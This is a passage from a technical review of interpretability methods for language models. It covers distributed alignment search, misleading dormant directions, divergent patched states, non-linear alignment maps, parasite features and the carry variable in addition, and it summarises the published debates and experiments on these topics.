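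The residual stream direction passed other tests. It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention, which the researchers computed from gradients without DAS. The S-Inhibition heads were also the only heads whose output along the residual stream direction depended on the name order. These results support the direction better than its 140.7 per cent effect does, because an effect larger than the whole vector's may come from the training objective. DAS found both this direction and the misleading one in the same layer of the model.

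### Changing a fact in a layer that may not store it

In the second experiment, the researchers took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a separate DAS direction for each pair in the MLP at the last token of the subject. Patching the direction often switched the answer, but patching the whole MLP activation, or the direction without its null-space part, had a negligible effect. This pattern was stronger than in the IOI task. In the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the difference between the two subjects' activations has a cosine of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the direction, but only about 0.4 with the rest.

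ROME, an editing method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. This adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how far the activation extends along another vector. Patching along a direction has the same form. Makelov and colleagues found interventions on single directions that closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without their null-space parts, these interventions raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. These findings may help explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where patching locates it.

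An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The redundant sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues describe are another possible explanation, and both could be true. A dormant direction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

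### Why a bottleneck is a safer place to patch

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix can write to almost any direction in the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron activity will write to the one that carries the signal. If the MLP normally plays no part in the task, that pattern is dormant. The MLP also receives the signal from the residual stream, and its neurons usually preserve enough of it to distinguish the inputs. Experiments give some support for each step of this general argument, but the researchers demonstrated the full effect in only two tasks.

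They recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking both a direction's effect on the output and the mechanism behind it. In the IOI task, the true signal bypasses the MLP, so a patch inside the MLP leaves that signal in place and adds a second one. In the residual stream, everything earlier layers have computed at a position passes through the patched vector, so no signal at that position can bypass it. Huang and Hahn give this as one reason to trust their patches of unsupervised subspaces. They add that their method looks for subspaces that share little information, whereas the two directions in the misleading example share a great deal.

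Dormant directions can still exist at a bottleneck, however. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS can exceed the total effect at the readout, even though no signal bypasses it, by combining a component that varies across the inputs with a different one that the output depends on.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first object that the test classifies a correct direction as an illusion. In the three-neuron network, both groups regard neuron 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), as correct. Its part outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and its part inside is (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues patch along only the part outside, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so 20 per cent of the effect remains.

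This result depends on a detail of the calculation. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, while the patch formula assumes a direction of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it accordingly. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic goes the other way:

| Direction | Output, full direction | Part outside the null space, not rescaled | Part outside the null space, rescaled |
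|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, both the correct direction and the misleading one pass the test. The network has a single output, so after rescaling every direction that affects it has the same part outside the null space, and the test gives the same result for all of them. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps more of its effect than the correct one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot define an illusion, though for a somewhat different reason than they give. The test can distinguish directions in GPT-2, where the matrix has 768 outputs.

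Wu and colleagues also object more broadly that null-space components are to be expected. Inputs vary a network's activations along certain directions, and these need not be orthogonal to the directions that later layers ignore. In the three-neuron network, for example, the activations vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected neuron 1. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but they consider this a fact about the geometry of representations. This is a good reason not to distrust a direction just because it has a null-space component. It is a weaker response to the GPT-2 experiment, where removing that component eliminated most of the effect.

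Wu and colleagues also dispute that the MLP direction was a success. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 4.2 per cent on a task that GPT-2 gets right about 92 per cent of the time. They interpret such a score as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, a single direction reached an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, and Makelov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

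The logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with only two possible names, the logit difference falls by half while the answer stays the same. But GPT-2's average logit difference in the IOI task is much larger, about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7 per cent takes the odds for the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the name-order signal and three read it, so changing a single component will rarely switch the answer. An effect of this size could still lead a researcher to include the MLP in the circuit.

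Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and evaluated on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for any other. The hypothesis was also trivial, since it predicted only that the model would give the source's answer. The published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, co-written by Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, accepts part of this point and says that the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. The IOI direction was tested on new names and wording, so overfitting does not explain its effect.

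In the three-neuron network, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. These results can be interpreted to mean either that the first two neurons play no part in the computation or that they contain two pathways that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that their data don't strictly exclude the second interpretation for the MLP in GPT-2. They consider it unlikely because almost every MLP between two communicating components, including those with random weights, would then contain strong pathways that cancel almost exactly.

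Rotating the small network's hidden layer can make (1, 1, 0) the axis that carries x, with one of the other two axes disconnected and the other dormant. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original neurons to these new coordinates. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reject such a rotation because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. Their conclusion about GPT-2 therefore depends partly on treating these components as natural units.

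### States that no ordinary input produces

The patched state (3, 2, 1) cannot occur in a normal run, because the neurons then always hold (x, 0, x). In a paper first posted in November 2025, Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and ask how often interventions produce them and when they matter. They compared natural and intervened activations for three methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. They measured divergence mainly by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the intervened activations were further from the natural ones than a second sample of natural activations was.

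Divergence is often harmless. If W is the weight matrix that reads an activation h, and a change d lies in its null space, then W(h + d) = Wh, so d can't affect anything after W. If later layers use only the sign of a variable, a patch may also combine a large value of one variable with a small value of another, a combination that no input produces, without changing the sign or the answer. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A change in W's null space doesn't affect W's output, but it would distort an account of what each neuron contributes to that output.

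Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, meaning parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Their example has four inputs and three hidden units:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Negative values become zero, and a positive sum means class A. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 1 detects one class A state, and unit 2 detects the other. Unit 3 is zero for all four states.

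To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, but units 1 and 2 are both zero and the whole score of 0.5 comes from unit 3. If the researcher then moves the state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the score drops to zero. The intervention's success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

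A divergent state can also have effects that go unnoticed in the experiment. In an extension of this network, an extra input represents context, and a high enough value produces a third answer, C. After the patch, the network still answers A for low values but switches to C above 0.75, a level at which natural inputs never produce C. An experimenter who tested only low values would have judged the patch successful. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Testing every context to find all such changes is not feasible.

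### Training subspaces to stay closer to natural states

One way to reduce these risks is to penalise divergence during training. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, which compares the patched activation with natural ones that have the intended values. Suppose a patch puts the starting month October into the question "two months after April". The target h_CL would be the average activation from real prompts that ask for two months after October. The loss is

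L_CL = ½ |h_new − h_CL|² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL),

and the total training loss is L_DAS + ε L_CL, where ε sets the strength of the penalty.

On the price-range task in Alpaca, adding this loss to Boundless DAS with a small ε moved the patched activations closer to the natural ones and left IIA about the same. The standard loss therefore doesn't distinguish between subspaces that predict the output about equally well, even though some of them produce more natural states than others.

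They then tried a modified loss, which compares only the parts of the activations inside the learned subspaces, on artificial activations with ten classes, two relevant features and 16 dimensions of noise. Training with this loss alone, without any reward for the right output, gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA was nearly perfect with both (0.999 and 0.997). The modified loss did better in a harder test, where the researchers trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the distance went with a fall of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the new classes.

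The method needs natural examples with the intended combination of values. The dataset in the Alpaca experiment contained few of them, so the researchers generated new prompts. Some interventions have no natural examples, such as one that moves Paris to Asia but keeps it in France. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, since their loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence.

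### Looking for hidden pathways that researchers planted

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states identifies the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways do nothing on any benchmark prompt, but can push the answer in either direction when an intervention takes a later layer outside its usual range. If a patch succeeds but switching the pathways off flips the answer back, the patch worked through the wrong mechanism.

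Distance at the patched site was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention had used the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successes through a planted pathway were farther from the nearest natural activation than other successes in only 21 to 46 per cent of comparisons. Chance would give 50 per cent, so these successes tended to be closer to natural states than the others. The figure never exceeded 62 per cent on either task. This weakens the case for minimising distance at the site alone, as the counterfactual latent loss does, although Liu and Chen did not test subspaces trained with that loss.

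Activity in later layers is more informative. Liu and Chen reran each patched input while holding every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test usually identified pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, and no variant of the test worked in all of those cases.

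DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were of the kind visible in individual neurons, they supplied more than half of the preference for the answer in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. These patches were all in the residual stream, so patching there does not prevent DAS from activating a dormant pathway later in the model. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on the planted pathways to under 5 per cent.

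The experiment shows that DAS will use a strong hidden pathway if one exists, but it doesn't measure how common such pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen found possible cases in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from the directions along which activations vary most and from the direction it would normally choose, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement at the last token relied on neurons outside their normal range. The check could have missed naturally occurring hidden pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range.

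### Whole-state patching also mixes states

Whole-state patching at a single position can also put the model in a state that no input produces. If a researcher patches the Louvre's activation into "The Colosseum is in" at a middle layer, attention in later layers combines it with activations at the words after "Colosseum", which may already contain information about the Colosseum.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions with components that the experimenter did not patch. They prove that the contribution of these interactions grows with the distance between the original activation and its replacement, and is negligible when the model is nearly linear between them. The interactions should therefore usually contribute less when the two prompts differ in a single word than when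 they are unrelated.

Researchers can check for this kind of disruption by repeating the intervention at a control position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far patching, steering and adding noise moved the activations of Gemma 3. The cosine between the original and changed activations stayed above 0.99. This is weak evidence against disruption, because activations from different prompts at the same position typically had a cosine of at least 0.997 with each other. But the same interventions one token later moved the activations by a comparable amount and had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would be expected to affect both positions similarly.

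## How flexible the map from activations to variables may be

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains only a rotation, so it can find a variable only if the model stores it in a linear subspace. When DAS scores badly, the model may lack the variable or store it in another form. A more flexible map could find variables that DAS misses, but it could also make a false hypothesis look true.

### From single neurons to non-linear functions

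An alignment map φ turns an activation into a new list of coordinates, some of which represent the causal variable. If φ can be reversed, patching works as it does with a rotation. It applies φ to the source and base activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to the result.

Each class of map in this table includes the one above it.

| Class | φ(h) | Assumption about the variable |
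|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | h | It has neurons of its own |
| Rotations | Rh, with R orthogonal | It has a subspace at right angles to everything else |
| Invertible linear maps | Ah, with A any invertible matrix | It has a subspace, at any angle to the others |
| Non-linear bijections | Any reversible function | The activation contains the information in some form |

For the last class, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses reversible residual networks. These split a vector into two halves and add a learned function of each half to the other in turn. Subtracting the same functions in the opposite order restores the original vector.

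Moving from rotations to invertible linear maps changes more than it seems to. If one coordinate represents the variable, the patch is

h_new = h_b + (r · Δ) w,

where r is the first row of A and w is the first column of its inverse. The patch reads the difference between source and base along r, and writes it along w. For a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. For a general linear map, they only have to satisfy r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 10), a difference of 1 in the first number changes the second number by 10. If the inputs differ by 1 in the first number only, patching one direction of a rotation can change the second by at most ½.

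### The carry, which rotations fail to isolate

The carry in two-digit addition gave poor results with every method in *MIB*. These are the interchange intervention accuracies (IIA), in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Mask on neurons | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Mask on principal components | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
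| Mask on autoencoder features | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole state | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

The benchmark paper describes the Gemma-2 results as chance and reports only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. It attributes the difference to tokenization, since Llama-3.1 writes a sum as one token and Gemma-2 writes it one digit at a time. The test leaves out problems that a model gets wrong, so the models' own mistakes don't explain either result.

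*MIB* suggests two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B somewhat supports the first. In their account, the model adds numbers on several circles at once, without computing a carry. But this account is incomplete, and it doesn't rule out a carry elsewhere in the model.

### Storing tokens by size instead of direction

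The non-linear code that the benchmark refers to comes from a study of gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Networks with 48 numbers in the state vector repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more repeated nearly all of them perfectly.

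The researchers first supposed that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. To test this, they used a version of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position. If the base is "X d Y c" and the source is "b 4 a 1", copying positions 1 and 3 should make the network write "b d a c". Their second hypothesis gave a subspace to each pair of neighbouring tokens, and their third was that the network marks position by magnitude. The table shows how often the network produced the predicted sequence, in per cent, for each state size:

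| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The idea of magnitude came from looking at the networks' gates, which control how much a new token can change each number in the state. In a network of size 1,024, the gates closed sharply and at different times, so that each position ended up with coordinates of its own. In one of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The final state is then roughly

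h = s₁ e(first token) + s₂ e(second token) + s₃ e(third token) + …,

where e gives each symbol a fixed vector and the scales shrink, for example from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. The first token dominates this sum, so the network writes it first. It then receives that token back as input and removes it from the state, which leaves the second token as the largest. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

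No linear subspace can isolate the second token, because a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs. To change the token at position j, Csordás and colleagues instead added

s_j ∘ (e(new token) − e(old token)),

with vectors and scales that they learned from data. This worked in 87 per cent of cases at size 64. When they fixed the terms that make the scale depend on position, instead of learning them, accuracy fell to 21 per cent.

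Other evidence supports this interpretation for the small networks. Probes failed to read the whole sequence from the final state at once but succeeded when they removed one token at a time, as expected if later tokens lie hidden under earlier ones. DAS also found linear subspaces in equally small networks that had learned to copy sequences without receiving their own outputs as input, so its failure on the original networks is unlikely to be due to their size.

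However, a non-linear intervention can also score well on a network that uses a linear code. In the largest networks (the last column of the table), a subspace for each position works perfectly and the gates show that the positions have separate coordinates, yet the magnitude intervention succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its learned scales can imitate gates that close one after another. They did not test transformers, but they suspect that large language models may be under similar pressure to compress, because they have to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions.

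### Gains in the 2025 shared task

The benchmark's competition gave researchers a chance to improve on rotations. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team entered the track on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small MLP to the step that mixes base and source features. The results for Llama-3.1 are average IIA over layers, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets and a dash where the report gives no result:

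| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the answer | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains for cities are large, at 8 to 12 points. But the MLP did no better than tanh alone, so its extra flexibility can't explain them. The team also used the MLP only during training. The gains may therefore come from a better way of training the features, and they are weak evidence that Llama-3.1 stores facts about cities non-linearly.

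Tanh made no difference for the carry, where the benchmark's researchers had hoped a richer feature space would help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* also warns that an expressive method may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model, and calls for more controls.

### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

This worry has a mathematical basis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any bijection, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The result covers all interventions that copy values from real inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

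- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The paper proves that this is almost surely true of transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
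- The network solves the task.

In the carry example, every problem has its own activation, so the map can send the activation for 17 + 25 to a carry of 1 in one coordinate and a code for the rest of the problem in the others. If a patch changes the carry to 0, the resulting combination of coordinates matches no real problem, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 32. IIA is then perfect, but the map has done the addition. The paper describes this construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

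A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that gradient descent can find it, so the researchers also trained reversible networks as maps. They returned to the 16-neuron network that compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the variables for "this pair is equal" were again much harder to find at the third layer than at the first. With a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was almost perfect at all three layers, so the variables had seemed to be lost at the third layer because of the choice of map. A flexible enough map also exceeded 80 per cent IIA at the first layer of a network with random weights.

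For one hypothesis, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map tested. Under this hypothesis, the network first copies the first object and then computes the answer directly. The researchers believe that the network does encode the first object, but that their reversible network was too small to use that encoding. Trained maps of this size evidently can't fit every algorithm, even where the theorem guarantees that some map can.

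The next experiments used the indirect object identification (IOI) task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. Reversible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. They also matched it, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem's last assumption therefore isn't necessary in practice.

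Simpler maps gave more informative results. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even though the largest model began to solve the task only at around step 3,000. One- and two-layer maps reached that level only later in training, and a linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Given this pattern, the researchers are inclined to think that the model stores the name order linearly, but they admit that they cannot formalize this intuition. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of a task.

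Researchers may miss variables that the model uses if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, finding one that works is not evidence that the model uses the variable. They have no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. Research on probes ran into the same problem, because a powerful enough classifier can learn a property that the model never uses. Researchers responded with control tasks, complexity penalties and measures of the trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but never agreed on one solution.

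Testing a map on new inputs is a partial check. When the researchers tested the IOI map on names that were not in training, IIA was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised particular names. But passing this test doesn't show that a map is correct, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading MLP direction worked on new names.

### A linear map can connect unrelated directions

Several of the same researchers later showed that linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to the subject's number. They imagine adding one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But a map can pick out a direction halfway between the neuron and the direction that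 controls the verb's number. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" then pushes the verb from "is" towards "are". Someone relying on this experiment would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, which is true of neither English nor the model.

The researchers call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, along which two kinds of input differ, with a steering direction, along which a change alters the output predictably. Real models have directions for gender without anyone adding a neuron. The dormant directions that Makelov's and Wu's groups disagreed about fit this pattern, but neither direction has to be dormant. A model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The patched state may then look like that of an ordinary plural sentence,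 so measuring its distance from natural states may do little to reveal the parasite feature.

The main theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can make this connection. In words, they are:

- Beyond a threshold on one side of the steering direction the model gives one answer, and beyond a threshold on the other side it gives the other.
- The two kinds of input fall into separate clusters along the discriminative direction.
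- The clusters are far enough apart, and tight enough, for a single scaling factor to work. It has to carry every activation across the steering thresholds when source and base come from different clusters, and leave the answer alone when they come from the same one.

Suppose that masculine subjects lie near −1 on the gender direction and feminine ones near +1, with differences of at most 0.1 within each group. All the subjects are singular and lie near −4 on the number direction, where values below −2 give "is" and values above 2 give "are". Suppose also that a map multiplies the gender difference between the source and the original sentence by 5 and adds the result along the number direction. If the source is feminine and the original is masculine, this adds 2 × 5 = 10, which moves the number value from −4 to 6, and the model prefers "are". If both subjects are feminine, the shift is at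 most 0.5, and the model still prefers "is". If the gender and number directions are at right angles and the subjects differ only in gender, patching one direction of a rotation shifts the number value by at most half the gender difference, or 1, which is too little to change the verb.

The researchers prove a similar theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions. Because a rotation can't amplify a difference, the gap between the clusters has to be large compared with the whole range of activations along the steering direction.

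Both proofs also assume that the unpatched model already gives the algorithm's answers. The gender example violates this assumption. If both subjects are feminine, the algorithm predicts "are", but the patch changes almost nothing and the model outputs "is". Sutter and colleagues counted no change as the correct result for such pairs. A researcher who scored these pairs against the algorithm would immediately reject the hypothesis, so this example is unlikely to mislead anyone. A hypothesis that fits the unpatched model's answers, as the carry hypothesis does, is more likely to mislead.

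### Finding parasites in trained models

To show that real models contain the necessary directions, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The patch then replaces the first coordinate.

In Pythia-1b and Qwen2-1.5b, this map made the subject's gender control the verb more strongly than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5b, patching at the best layer changed the log odds of plural against singular verbs by 2.83 with the map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT2-medium, the rotation did just as well, at 2.53 against 2.46 for the map. Ordinary DAS may therefore have found a parasite in GPT2-medium, although the researchers leave this open.

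In another test, Llama-3.1-8b had to judge reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to link the topic to the judgement, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On reviews with new nouns and adjectives, patching between topics made the target judgement 37 times as likely relative to the other one. This parasite was less clean, because patching between two reviews on the same topic also changed the judgement.

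### The carry with a slightly more flexible map

The same map succeeded on the carry, where rotations had failed. Sutter and colleagues trained it on last-token activations in Llama-3.1-8b, using 34,400 pairs of addition problems. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, the patch should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. At layer 20, the map did this with high accuracy. On its own, this result would look like the discovery *MIB* had hoped for, a carry variable that rotations could not isolate.

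The researchers then moved the activations of test problems to points all over the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal. Moving the activations along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. Both groups lay in the region where the answer didn't change.

This arrangement is hard to reconcile with a real carry variable. If the plane held the carry, moving a problem with a carry to where the problems without one lie should lower its answer by 10, but it has no effect. The patch works only because it copies one slanted coordinate and leaves the other at its base value, which moves the activation to a place where neither group normally lies. Copying both coordinates should therefore have no effect, just as patching neurons 1 and 2 together had none in Makelov and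 colleagues' small network.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on a real dependency, number agreement between subject and verb. In that case, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

Next, they removed the plane from the activation at layer 20 and let the model continue. Its accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13 points. The learned plane may matter very slightly more than a random one, but the model can clearly add without it.

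Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss in a removal test doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the missing part, because later layers sometimes compensate for it. They don't always compensate so well, though. The same model lost most of its accuracy on addition when Feucht and colleagues set 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero. Their results also give another reason to doubt a carry at layer 20, because the model no longer needs the carry once it has the sum, and on their addition prompts the sum was already easy to replace after layer 18.

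The most informative control kept the problems, the layer and the map but changed the prediction. The researchers trained the patch to add or subtract n instead of 10 when the carry changed, for every n from 1 to 9. No sensible algorithm for addition changes the answer by 3 because of a carry, yet the map achieved at least 96.6 per cent for every n. We should therefore expect success with 10 whether or not the model has a carry variable. That success is not evidence for the variable, but the control does not show that the variable is absent, and the researchers note that the model might still represent the carry non-linearly.

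### Distinguishing a real code from a parasite

Researchers could use the control with other values of n much more widely. A researcher who trains a flexible map for a plausible hypothesis can train the same kind of map, on the same inputs, for several absurd ones. If the absurd hypotheses score equally well, the plausible one's score is not evidence for it. If they fail, the map is at least not flexible enough to fit every hypothesis. Arora and colleagues use arbitrary answers in CausalGym for a similar purpose.

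A second test is to look at where the activations from ordinary inputs lie. If the model uses the variable, changing the input should move the activation into the region that produces the new answer, whereas with a parasite only the patch reaches that region. The test doesn't require a linear map, but it is easy to see in a plane and would be much harder to carry out in a code with hundreds of dimensions.

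Calling a feature a parasite also requires judging that its two directions are causally unrelated. Sutter and colleagues don't define this formally, but they consider it sufficient that the directions concern unrelated properties of the text, or that moving along one doesn't affect where the other changes the output. Gender and verb number easily meet the first condition, but the carry doesn't because the tens digit of a sum depends on it, so the researchers had to rely on the geometry and the controls.

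Theory could narrow the choice of maps before any training. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that the space of possible maps is practically unconstrained and proposes using linguistic theory to set explicit constraints that experiments could refute. For example, English grammar rules out a link between gender and verb number. But a model might not process language, let alone arithmetic, the way a theory written for humans describes.

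The onion representation is an example of a better-supported non-linear code. The researchers had seen the gates close gradually before they designed the intervention, and their explanation correctly predicted which probes would fail. Their map was also fairly rigid. At size 64, it had 30 × 64 numbers for the symbols and 4 × 64 for the scales, or 2,176 in all, while a rotation matrix for the same state has 4,096 entries. So a non-linear map based on a specific hypothesis can have fewer adjustable numbers than DAS, which makes it less likely than a general-purpose network to find a variable that the model doesn't have.

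Nobody has yet proposed such a specific non-linear code for the carry. To be convincing, it would have to fail when used to change the answer by 3, work on sums unlike those in its training data, and identify a part of the activation whose removal harms performance more on problems with a carry than on problems without one.
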